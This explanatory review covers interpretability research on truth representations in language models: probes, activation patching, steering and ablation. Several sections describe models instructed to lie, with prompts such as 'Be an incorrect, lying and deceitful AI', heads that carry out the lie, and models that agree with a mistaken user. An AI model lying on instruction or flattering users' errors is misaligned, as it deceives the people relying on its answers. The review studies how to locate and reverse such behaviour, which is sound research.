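# Causal interventions on truth representations in language models

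## What separates reading truth inside a model from showing that the model uses it?

A small classifier can often tell from a language model's internal activity whether the statement the model has just processed is true or false. Its success doesn't show whether that activity influences what the model then writes. To test this, researchers use causal interventions on truth representations, changing the internal activity while the model runs and checking whether its answers change. The results matter to anyone who hopes to detect or correct a model's falsehoods using its internal activity.

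### How a transformer produces an answer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each token enters as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running vector is the token's residual stream, and its value at a particular layer is an activation, usually written h. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

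Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers. A head gives each earlier token a weight and adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the current token's residual stream. The rest of the layer processes each token separately. So if a model computes at a full stop that the preceding sentence is false, this can affect a later answer only if heads in later layers carry the information there.

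### Probes and truth directions

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label from activations. To build a truth probe, they run a model on many statements with known labels, record the activation h at one layer and one token for each statement, fit the classifier to part of the data and test it on the rest. Marks and Tegmark did this with Meta's LLaMA-2 models in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), using plain sentences that place a city in a country or translate a Spanish word. They recorded the activation at the punctuation mark that ends each sentence.

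Most truth probes are linear. They multiply each number in h by a weight, add up the products and compare the total with a threshold. The weights form a vector, w, which defines a direction in activation space. The further h lies along w, the more confidently the probe labels the statement true.

Logistic regression converts the total into a probability and adjusts the weights w until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Difference in means needs no such optimization. Researchers average the activations of the true statements (μ⁺) and of the false ones (μ⁻), then take μ⁺ − μ⁻ as the direction.

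Difference in means and logistic regression can give different directions even on clean data. Suppose an activation has only two coordinates. Truth adds 1 to the first coordinate and falsehood subtracts 1, while an unrelated feature of varying strength f adds f to both. True statements then sit at (f + 1, f) and false ones at (f − 1, f). If f has the same average in both groups, the difference in means is (2, 0), which is the direction in which truth moves the activation. Logistic regression instead gives the direction (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels f and separates the statements perfectly. Marks and Tegmark describe the same weakness with a different hypothetical example. They also prove that with unlimited data, and the same spread in both groups, logistic regression finds the difference in means multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix,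 the table of how the coordinates vary together. The best boundary between true and false therefore need not be perpendicular to the difference in means, which matters little for reading an activation but a good deal for intervening on it.

### What a high probe score leaves open

A probe score measures how well activations at one place in the model correlate with whether a statement is true. It does not show what later layers do with those activations. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes information, meaning that activity correlates with something upstream of it, from use, meaning that the activity plays a part downstream. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, though people don't use that information to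 find their way around the city.

A probe can find information in a transformer that cannot affect the answer. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the final token's vector alone, and no attention heads remain to move information there from earlier tokens. If a probe reads a statement's truth from an earlier token's vector at that point, the model cannot use that information in predicting the next token. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar result in vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the final layers, probes recovered the count well from image regions that contained objects, but replacing the activations there with others had little effect on the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes performed poorly on the same regions, yet replacing the activations did change the answer. A poor probe score therefore does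 not show that the model makes no use of a component.

Even when a model uses the information, a probe may find a different direction from the one the model uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions. Accuracy alone therefore cannot identify the direction the model depends on, if there is one. A powerful probe may also have memorized its examples. Researchers check for this with control tasks, training the same kind of probe on random labels. If it succeeds there too, its success on the real labels reveals little about the model. Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present.

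In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model uses the information that a probe can decode from it. They removed information about linguistic features, such as parts of speech, from the model's activations and measured how far its performance fell. According to Millière, features that a probe could decode very accurately did not always matter much to the model's predictions.

### Patching, steering and ablation

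To find out whether later layers use an activation, researchers change it and let the rest of the computation run on.

In activation patching, researchers replace h with h′, the activation at the same layer and token in a run on a different prompt. Marks and Tegmark used pairs of prompts that each ended in a claim for the model to judge. In one pair, the claims were that Chicago is in Canada and that Toronto is in Canada. They saved the activations from the Toronto run, inserted them one at a time into the Chicago run, and measured how much each one shifted the relative probability of TRUE and FALSE. But a patch transfers everything in h′. An activation taken at the word "Toronto" may flip the answer simply because it supplies a different city, without yet encoding whether the statement is true.

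Steering changes a model's activation h along one direction d and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Researchers multiply d by a strength a and add it, so that h becomes h + a·d. When d is a truth direction, positive values of a push the activation toward "true" and negative values push it toward "false". The size of a matters because a large enough push along almost any direction will disturb a model's output. Marks and Tegmark set the length of the push so that it changes the probe's output as much as moving from the average false statement to the average true one.

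Directional ablation removes a direction d from a model's activation h. If d has length 1, d·h measures how much of h lies along d, and ablation replaces h with h − (d·h)d. This sets the component along d to zero for every statement and leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged. A probe that reads only along d then gives every statement the same score. Truth may still be readable along some other direction, which is why researchers developed concept erasure methods that remove all linearly readable traces of a label.

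Patching and steering provide evidence that an activation or direction is sufficient for a change in behaviour, meaning that altering it and nothing else in the run is enough to produce the change. Ablation provides evidence of necessity, meaning that the model cannot behave as before without that activation or direction.

Both inferences have gaps. A successful push shows that later layers respond to d, but the push may create an activation that ordinary text never produces, and the model may normally reach its answer another way. A failed ablation is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, since the model may hold a second copy elsewhere or, as Harding (2023) suggests in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, have back-up mechanisms that cancel the effect of the intervention. A successful ablation isn't conclusive either, because the edit may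 also damage something else the model needs. In Harding's hypothetical example, researchers remove the information about whether nouns are singular or plural, and the model's verb agreement collapses. They conclude that the model relied on that information, but their edit had also scrambled its analysis of the sentence structure.

### When an activation counts as a representation of truth

Philosophers who study these models have tried to explain what makes an activation represent a property rather than merely correlate with it. Harding proposes three conditions: the activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property for a particular input.

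Harding gives a test for each condition. A successful probe shows that an activation carries information about a property. To show that the model uses this information, researchers reduce it by intervening on the activation, while leaving information about other properties alone, and the model should then perform worse. To test for misrepresentation, they take an input where the model errs and move the activation toward the correct label, which should improve performance. Harding treats the conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition, and accepts that an activation can meet them to varying degrees.

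The condition on misrepresentation separates two kinds of failure that can lead a model to call a false statement true. If the model's activation lies on the "true" side, the model misrepresents the fact, and correcting the activation should correct the answer. If the activation lies on the "false" side, the error arises later in the computation, for instance from a tendency to agree with whatever the user asserts.

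An early experiment on grammar shows what passing such a test looks like. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) studied an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word and carries a memory forward. English verbs agree with their subjects, but nouns in between can mislead a model into choosing the wrong form. The researchers trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether the main verb should be singular or plural. In the upper layer, probes were about 90% accurate on sentences where the network chose the right verb, but only a little over 60% accurate where it chose the wrong one. The problem often began at the subject, well before any misleading noun appeared.

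The researchers then paused the network just after the subject, adjusted its activations by a small step that brought the probe's prediction closer to the correct label, and let it continue. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on a standard agreement test, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on grammatical nonsense sentences, where meaning gives no help. In a sentence about an official estimate issued in 2003, the network had slightly preferred "suggest"; after the correction it clearly preferred "suggests", and its predictions for the words in between hardly changed. The correction depended on labels that the researchers supplied, so it is not a practical way to improve a model's grammar. It is fairly strong evidence that the network uses the information the probe reads, although the paper reports no comparison with random steps of the same size.

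Yetman proposes a rival list of conditions that leaves out misrepresentation. The internal state must carry exploitable information about a feature, exploiting that information must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman requires robust behaviour where others require success, because someone who holds a map of Toronto upside down will get lost as reliably as someone who holds it correctly will arrive. This difference matters in practice for truth, since a model instructed to answer falsely may rely on its information about truth to get every answer wrong.

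### Measuring the effect on answers

Researchers measure an intervention by its effect on the model's behaviour. The simplest behaviour to measure is a forced judgment, in which the model must follow a statement with TRUE or FALSE. To measure answers to questions, many studies use TruthfulQA, a benchmark by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans. Its 817 questions invite common misconceptions. Its MC1 score is the share of questions on which the model gives the single true option a higher probability than every false one.

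For any behaviour, an experiment has to establish the effect's size, direction and selectivity. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) report figures for all three in *Decodability is Not Causality*, a preprint on a single model. They told Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, to answer factual statements incorrectly. They then split its activations into thousands of component features and removed small groups of these features.

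The size of an intervention's effect means little without a comparison. The model flipped 13% of its True/False answers after the removal of 16 features that both the truth probe and the model's output were sensitive to, and 27% after the removal of 54. Removing equally large groups of features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped about 6%, and removing random groups flipped about 1%. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the shared features flipped 12% and the probe-only features 8.5%, with random groups still at 1%. For steering, the matching control is a random or unrelated direction applied at the same strength. Marks and Tegmark measure effect size on a fixed scale with the normalized indirect effect, the share of the gap between a model's outputs on true and false statements that an intervention closes.

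The direction of flipped answers matters because a total count can hide what an intervention did. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the features, 86 of the model's answers to 800 statements flipped from True to False and 4 from False to True. Accuracy under the instruction to deceive did not rise above 40%. The features therefore controlled which word the model chose, and removing them did not restore honesty.

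Selectivity is the degree to which an intervention changes only the targeted behaviour. In the Gemma experiment, every output remained a valid True or False, and next-token probabilities shifted only slightly overall, which makes general damage an unlikely explanation for the flips. But one-word answers can reveal few kinds of damage. Researchers who steer longer answers also have to check that the model still writes fluently, answers when it knows the answer, and gets unrelated tasks right.

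## Where in the model is a statement's truth worked out?

Researchers have to find a model's representation of truth before they can change it. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model has 40 layers, so a 45-token prompt produces 1,800 activations in the residual stream, any of which might represent whether a statement is true. Activation patching narrows the search to the tokens and layers where swapping in an activation from another prompt changes the model's answer.

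### Swapping Chicago for Toronto

Marks and Tegmark started with a three-line prompt. The first line states that Tokyo is in Japan and is labeled TRUE, and the second states that Hanoi is in Poland and is labeled FALSE. The third reads "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and leaves the label for the model to fill in. A second prompt only replaces Chicago with Toronto, which makes the last statement true.

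They patched activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and layer at a time, and recorded log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) after each patch. A difference of zero means the model gives the two labels equal probability, and a difference of 2 means it makes TRUE about seven times as likely as FALSE. Patches at tokens before the city's name can't affect the result, because the two prompts and their activations are identical up to that point.

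In the 13B model, three groups of activations had a clear effect when swapped. The first is over the city's name in the early layers, where a swap probably just supplies a different city. The last is over the final token in the later layers, where the activations already encode the model's answer. When Marks and Tegmark applied the model's output step directly to these activations, the top predictions were words like "true" and "TRUE". The middle group is over the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, and ends at layer 15.

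The groups follow one another because a swap works only while later layers still read that activation. Once attention heads have copied the information elsewhere, changing the original no longer works. The first and last groups would probably appear in almost any task. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes patching on a grammar exercise in which models including OLMo-2-13B had to fill in who saw the student. The position where patching had an effect also moved from the subject of the sentence to the final token over successive layers.

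Marks and Tegmark interpreted the middle group as representing the statement's truth value because it sits at the full stop, where the model has processed the whole statement but has not yet reached the request for a label, and because a swap there changes the label. They note that Curt Tigges and colleagues had found that models similarly gather information about sentiment at punctuation marks.

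The swap alone can't confirm this reading, because a patch transfers everything in the activation. The activation at the full stop might encode whether the statement is true, or it might encode a summary such as "Toronto, Canada" that later layers use to work out whether it is true. It might also reflect how strongly the model associates the two names, which correlates with truth in simple statements like these. Marks and Tegmark then added a truth direction to the middle group, which is a more specific test because it does not transfer the rest of the Toronto activation.

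The middle group found in the 13B model also appeared in the 7B model. In the 70B model, it appeared for statements about cities but not for statements about the meaning of Spanish words. All the swaps went from the true run into the false one.

### The heads behind instructed lying

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, used patching to find where an instruction to lie takes effect in LLaMA-2-70b-chat. They asked the model true/false questions with a system prompt that told it either to be honest or to lie. To make sure wrong answers did not come from ignorance, they kept only statements that a model a tenth the size had classified correctly and confidently. They also supplied the opening words of the reply, because without them the model tended to answer "False" to any statement when told to lie.

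With the best lying prompts, the model got fewer than 5% of the answers right. Guessing would give about 50%, so to score this low the model must have worked out which answers were true.

Campbell and colleagues then copied the outputs of attention heads from the honest run into the lying run at the last 25 tokens, five layers at a time. Copying layers 19 to 23 raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%. To find which heads mattered, they left one head at a time out of the copying on 50 statements of scientific fact. Leaving out any of 46 heads, 0.9% of the heads in the model, lowered accuracy. Copying only these 46 gave 83% correct answers on the full set of scientific facts, compared with 64% when they copied every head in the five layers. Campbell and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining heads work against the honest answer, or that copying so much at once adds noise.

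Patching the same heads also improved accuracy on other topics, though unevenly. Under the same prompts, it raised accuracy on cities from 4.5% to 68.8%, but on inventions only from 19.7% to 40.2%, which is still worse than guessing.

This experiment doesn't show that the model works out truth in these 46 heads, because it changed the instructions and kept the statement the same. A swap therefore transfers whatever the instructions altered. In the Chicago and Toronto experiment, only the statement changed, so a swap could transfer its truth. Probes on the same 46 heads suggest that the model works out truth before the inversion happens. Up to about layer 23, many probes trained on the honest run also worked on the lying run. After that, many of them gave the opposite label, with accuracy as low as 10%. Campbell and colleagues leave open whether the signal that flips represents truth, the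 intention to lie, or the word the model is about to produce.

The model also does some of this computation before the final token of the prompt. Copying the 46 heads at the final token alone raised accuracy on scientific facts from 4.4% to 8.8%. Copying them over the last five tokens raised it to 35.2%, and over the last fifteen to 70.4%.

### Do the same locations recur in newer models?

More recent studies use different tasks and interventions, so their findings about where truth is worked out match the LLaMA-2 results only loosely. The findings agree somewhat more on the layers than on the tokens.

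Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie when answering questions such as what the capital of Australia is. They set the outputs of chosen components to zero instead of patching them. The model prepared much of the lie at the marker tokens that chat models insert between the user's question and the reply. These tokens took in information from the word "Australia" around layer 10 and from the instruction to lie around layers 11 and 12, and the final token took in the result around layer 13. The markers did not play this role when the model told the truth. Zeroing 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to the rate of ordinary errors, on questions that the model normally got right and could lie about almost perfectly.

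Those layers lie between 30% and 40% of the way through the model. The middle group in LLaMA-2-13B ends at 38%, and the layers that Campbell and colleagues picked out lie about a quarter of the way through their model. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) compared activations after right and wrong answers without intervening on them. The gap was widest about a third of the way through LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral 7B. This is weak evidence about where truth is worked out, because a fairly wide gap also appeared for questions where factual knowledge did not separate the two answers. Some of the gap may come from giving the model two different words.

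The full stop's role has been less consistent across models. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models to reason from rules, for example to infer that Harry is round from the statements that he is tall and that tall people are round. At each layer, they set the activations to zero either at the full stops and question marks or everywhere else. The punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of the 12 layers of GPT-2, in one of the 24 layers of a DeepSeek model, and in no layer of a Gemma model. Reasoning from rules in the prompt is a different task from judging facts, so this doesn't overturn the LLaMA-2 result, but it does make it unsafe to assume that a new model gathers information about a statement's truth at the full stop.

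In two studies from 2026, the models' judgments depended little on the tokens where one would expect to find them. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions. Probes could already read information about the correct option at the end of the list of options, but patching the part of the activation that the probe reads had a negligible effect there. Patching had a strong effect only at the last token before the answer.

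*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) examines how models judge whether a syllogism is valid. The researchers trained a sequence of artificial input vectors that changed the model's verdict when placed before the prompt. They then copied in activations, at one layer, from a run without the vectors. In 24 cases from a Gemma model, copying activations across the whole prompt undid 79% of the change. Copying them only at the token before the answer undid about 1%, and copying them only across the syllogism undid almost nothing. The verdict depended either on the tokens around the syllogism, which included the instruction and the key to the answer labels, or on several places at once.

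In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell whether a model's own answer to a question was correct, then blocked attention to the key words of the question. Across 12 models, this changed some of the probes' predictions a good deal and others hardly at all. The predictions that hardly changed also stayed much the same when the researchers removed the question and gave the model only its answer. So the truth signal depends on how the answer relates to the question in some cases, and comes from the answer itself in others. The first case was more common for well-known subjects and the second for obscure ones.

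But Luo and colleagues measured the probe's prediction and did not test whether the model's answers depend on either source. A probe's predictions can differ greatly from the model's answers. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes perfectly identified whether negated statements were true in two base models, but the models' answers barely depended on this information or contradicted it.

### Why the direction of a patch matters

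Patching true activations into a false run and patching false activations into a true run can produce different maps of which components matter. Suppose two heads each carry the statement's truth to the final token, and the model answers TRUE if either one signals "true". Copying one head's output from the true run into the false run flips the answer, so that head looks important. Copying one head's output from the false run into the true run changes nothing, because the other head still signals "true". If the model answers TRUE only when both heads signal "true", the two results are reversed. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) explains that patching activations from a correct run into an altered one tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, while the opposite swap shows which components are necessary.

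Campbell and colleagues patched the same 46 heads in both directions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on scientific facts under four instructions to lie. In the second row, the reply also has a different opening.

| Instruction in the lying run | Lying run | Lying run with honest heads | Honest run | Honest run with lying heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be an incorrect, lying and deceitful AI | 4.4 | 83.0 | 96.2 | 19.5 |
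| Answer in a lying manner | 2.5 | 98.1 | 99.4 | 32.7 |
| Manipulate the user with wrong answers | 2.5 | 78.0 | 96.2 | 18.2 |
| Answer in a deceptive manner | 8.2 | 88.7 | 96.2 | 71.1 |

With the first three instructions, patching the heads produced most of the effect in both directions. With the fourth, patching in the honest heads made the lying run almost fully honest, but patching in the lying heads left the honest run mostly honest. The difference was larger for statements about companies, where the lying run rose from 2.3% to 97.7% and the honest run fell only from 98.4% to 95.3%. One likely reason is that the researchers had chosen the heads for their ability to restore honesty. A different set of heads may induce lying under a given instruction, and patching in one direction would not have revealed that.

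### When other components compensate

Harding's warning about back-up mechanisms also applies to attention heads that carry information about truth. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked the heads of twelve open-weight models by how much their output at the last prompt token differed between true and false statements. Patching the heads that ranked high both on these statements and on prompts where a user asserts something false had strong effects. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, restoring these heads' signals recovered 90% to 102% of the gap between the two runs, while restoring other heads' signals recovered almost nothing.

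Yet disabling these heads barely changed how accurately the models judged facts. Accuracy went from 69% to 70% in Gemma-2-2B and from 68.5% to 67.5% in Qwen2.5-32B. It stayed at 50% in Qwen3-8B, but that is chance level on a true/false task, so it had little room to fall. The heads carry a signal about truth and can pass it on, but the other two models can evaluate facts without them.

At 70 billion parameters, the heads also failed the test of necessity for the behaviour Pandey mainly studied, agreement with a mistaken user. Pandey attributes this to redundancy in larger models, which is plausible. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reaches a similar view of how models recall facts. But redundancy could be offered to explain any failed ablation. Silencing the suspected back-ups together with the original heads would test whether it explains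 this one.

### Good practice in patching

*Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow conditional rules, shows several of the precautions that these problems call for. The researchers always ran both directions. They also scored every patch by the share of the gap it closed, much as the normalized indirect effect does:

R = (LD after the patch − LD before) / (LD in the donor run − LD before)

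LD is the difference between the model's scores for the two possible answers, and the donor run is the one that supplies the activation. If LD is −2 before the patch, +2 in the donor run and +1 after the patch, R is 3/4, meaning the patch has closed three quarters of the gap. A raw difference in log probability, like the one in the Chicago and Toronto map, doesn't show how much of the gap a patch has closed.

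The third precaution deals with patches that break the model. A damaged model may give almost no probability to either answer but still give one slightly more than the other, which would look like a flip. The researchers therefore counted a flip only if the two answers together kept at least 30% of the probability.

Controls also matter. Pandey compared the chosen heads with random heads whose outputs had the same magnitude, and Luo and colleagues compared the key words of a question with randomly chosen ones. Researchers who select heads by searching for the largest effect need to test them on new statements and prompts, as Campbell and colleagues did, because a search over hundreds of heads on 50 statements will select some by chance.

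### Finding a fact does not show where to edit it

It seems natural to intervene where patching has found the information, and a well-known test of this idea concerns the recall of facts. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a form of patching called causal tracing. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which in one example cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restore the original activations at one token, over a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the probability comes back. On average, restoring early and middle layers at the last token of the subject had the largest effect. Meng and colleagues took this as a guide to where the model stores facts, and built an editing method called ROME that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one such layer.

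Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits to a given fact succeed most at the layers where tracing finds it. They traced 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and used ROME to replace each fact with a falsehood at various layers. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and the tracing results added 0.1%.

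Part of the reason is that ROME works at almost any layer. Hase and colleagues found that its average success was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Success varied more when they tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, but tracing still explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers at others, so an edit could store a fact at many layers even though the model itself uses only some of them to store it.

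They conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing finds where a running model carries a piece of information, while an edit's success depends on where a change most affects the output. Their experiments edited weights to change single facts, whereas truth interventions alter activations to change a judgment, so their numerical results don't carry over. But using tracing to choose where to intervene on truth makes the same assumption that failed for editing, that the best place to make a change is where the information is found. A map like that of Marks and Tegmark gives researchers candidate places to intervene, but it doesn't show that intervening there will work best.

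## Can adding a truth direction flip a true/false judgment?

After patching the activations around the full stop, Marks and Tegmark added a single truth direction to those activations without changing the statement. In LLaMA-2-13B, this made the model label false statements TRUE almost as confidently as it labels true ones.

### From cities and numbers to Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark trained each direction on one topic and tested it on another, so that it could not work through features specific to its training topic. They trained some directions on statements that place a city in a country, with or without their negations ("is not in"), and others on comparisons of numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." The test statements were about the meaning of Spanish words, for example that "silla" means "neighbor". Each prompt contained two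 labeled examples, one false and one true, followed by the test statement for the model to label.

The researchers scaled each push θ to suit its probe. With p as the probe's output, and μ⁻ and μ⁺ as the average false and true activations, the rule is

p(μ⁻ + θ) = p(μ⁺)

For difference in means, θ is μ⁺ − μ⁻. For a probe that points in another direction, the rule gives a shorter push. In the earlier example with two coordinates, the difference in means (2, 0) has length 2, while the logistic regression push (1, −1) has length 1.41. The comparison between methods therefore equalizes the effect on each probe, not the size of the push.

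Marks and Tegmark added the truth direction θ to the middle group of activations, around the full stop, for false statements and subtracted it for true ones. In the 13B model, this group covers two tokens in each of several neighbouring layers. The residual stream carries each change forward, so the changes can accumulate. By the last of these layers, the total may be several times the distance between the average activations for false and true statements.

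### The normalized indirect effect

The measure starts from the probability difference PD = P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), averaged over many statements. Call it PD⁻ for false statements and PD⁺ for true ones, and mark the values after the push with an asterisk. The normalized indirect effect (NIE) is then

false → true: NIE = (PD⁻* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

true → false: NIE = (PD⁺* − PD⁺) / (PD⁻ − PD⁺)

Suppose a model's probability difference is −0.6 on false statements and +0.8 on true ones, a gap of 1.4. If adding the direction raises the value for false statements to +0.5, the shift is 1.1 and the NIE is 1.1/1.4 = 0.79. The NIE can also exceed 1. If subtracting the direction lowers the value for true statements to −0.7, which is below the normal value for false ones, the NIE is 1.5/1.4 = 1.07.

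A positive NIE does not guarantee a flip. In the same example, an NIE of 0.33 would leave false statements at about −0.14, so the model would still lean toward FALSE. Because the NIE compares averages, it doesn't give the share of individual statements whose label changed.

### What the pushes achieved

The table gives the NIE on Spanish words for directions from difference in means (DM) and logistic regression (LR).

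| Training statements | Method | 13B, false → true | 13B, true → false | 70B, false → true | 70B, true → false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | DM | .77 | .90 | .58 | .89 |
| Cities | LR | .13 | .19 | .55 | .99 |
| Cities and negations | DM | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
| Cities and negations | LR | .33 | .52 | .61 | 1.00 |
| "Larger than" | DM | .71 | .79 | .67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" | LR | .28 | .27 | .61 | .96 |
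| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | DM | .26 | .53 | .66 | 1.03 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | LR | .07 | .13 | .54 | 1.02 |

In the 13B model, difference in means did better in every comparison, usually by a wide margin, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. It also did better than contrast-consistent search, a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that finds a direction from pairs of opposite statements without being told which is true. That method reached .31 and .73 when trained on cities and negations. Part of the advantage of difference in means may come from adding a longer vector, and part from logistic regression's tendency to tilt its direction away from unrelated features.

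At 70B, the gap between the methods shrinks. With cities and negations, difference in means still does better from false to true (.81 against .61), but logistic regression does slightly better from true to false (1.00 against .95). The directions that logistic regression finds work well in this larger model, although the 13B results alone might have suggested that the model barely uses them.

Most pushes were also better at making true statements look false than at making false ones look true. This may be because a push could make the model answer FALSE just by disrupting the match between a Spanish word and its translation. It's harder to see how general damage would make the model accept that "silla" means "neighbor", so the false → true column is probably the harder test.

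### Why the negations matter

The negated statements help separate truth from the association between a city and its country. Suppose truth shifts the activation by t, and a familiar pairing such as Paris and France shifts it by a. Among plain statements, the true ones contain the familiar pairings, so the difference in means is t + a. Among negated statements, the false ones contain them ("Paris is not in France"), so the difference is t − a. Training on equal numbers of both cancels a and leaves t. In the 13B model, this raised the NIE from .77 to .85 and from .90 to .97, which suggests that the effect came mostly from truth rather than association.

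The number comparisons give the opposite result. In the 13B model, training on "larger than" statements alone gave .71 and .79, but adding "smaller than" statements cut these to .26 and .53. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising because the probes trained on both sets were more accurate on the Spanish statements. The same arithmetic may explain the drop. True "larger than" statements put the bigger number first and true "smaller than" statements put it last, so training on both cancels whatever part of the direction encodes the order. If losing that part caused the drop, much of the original effect came from something other than truth.

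This explanation fits their plots of the activations. In the 13B model, true and false statements separate in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70B model, they separate in a common direction, and adding "smaller than" made almost no difference to the NIE. But the explanation assumes that the effects of different features add up, and the researchers didn't test it. Even a direction trained to separate likely from unlikely text, with no truth labels, reached NIEs of .70 and .54 in the 13B model.

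### Repeating the experiment

Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, repeated part of the experiment with their own software. They computed the difference in means for cities and negations from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, and added or subtracted it at the two positions around the full stop in layers 8 to 14. They obtained .88 from false to true and .98 from true to false, close to the original .85 and .97. A coding error is therefore unlikely to explain the original result, but the replication doesn't show whether the result holds for other models or kinds of statement.

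In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) steered newer models along difference-in-means directions. This switched the True/False labels of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and SmolLM3-3B in almost all cases, and those of Qwen3-4B less reliably. They report the best layer and strength for each case, so their result shows that a flip is possible in these models, but not how often a setting chosen in advance would produce one.

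In their main experiment, they compared the truth direction for a statement on its own with the direction for the same statement with relevant text, such as a fact-check or a film synopsis. The two directions were nearly at right angles in the early layers and closest in the middle layers, but they never coincided. A direction trained on statements alone may therefore be less effective when the prompt also supplies evidence.

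Fewer studies have replicated these interventions on large models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained truth probes on models up to Llama-3.1-70B, but did not test whether the models use the directions those probes find. The evidence that the gap between methods narrows at 70B still comes mainly from the original experiment.

### Several directions that flip the same judgment

A successful push along one direction leaves open whether other directions would work too. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for them in five Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They showed the models simple statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals, and asked for "Yes" or "No". They did not compute a direction from average activations. They started from a candidate and adjusted it step by step to reduce a total loss

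L = λ₁L_add + λ₂L_ablate + λ₃L_retain

L_add is low when adding the direction makes the model answer "Yes" to false statements. L_ablate is low when removing it makes the model answer "No" to true ones. L_retain measures how much the intervention changes the model's replies to ordinary instructions. The three λs weight these losses.

Yu and colleagues searched for up to five such directions at right angles to one another. They also wanted every mixture of these directions with no negative weights to work. These mixtures form a cone, which for two directions is the quarter-plane between them. The researchers drew 64 random mixtures from each cone and measured how many correct answers became wrong when they removed each mixture from the activations.

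| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

A single direction was enough to flip true/false judgments in all five models. Only the three larger models also had five-dimensional cones in which nearly every mixture of directions worked. Yu and colleagues conclude that several independent directions control these judgments, and that difference in means captures only one of them.

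However, the switching rate is a weak measure of control over truth, because the researchers removed the directions from true statements, to which the correct answer was always "Yes". A model that answered "No" to everything after the intervention would therefore score 100%. The search has the same weakness, since any direction that makes "Yes" more likely relative to "No" reduces both L_add and L_ablate. The directions also worked best at the last token of the prompt, 60% to 75% of the way through the model, where it may already be computing its answer. Marks and Tegmark intervened earlier, at the full stop and in layers up to about a third of the way through.

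Two observations make it less likely that the search only found a way to control one English word. When the researchers allowed any reply, the models occasionally answered "Sí" or "Nein" after the intervention. The same search also found no meaningful cone for sentiment, so it does not succeed with every concept. Still, both observations would also fit a general direction for agreeing or disagreeing.

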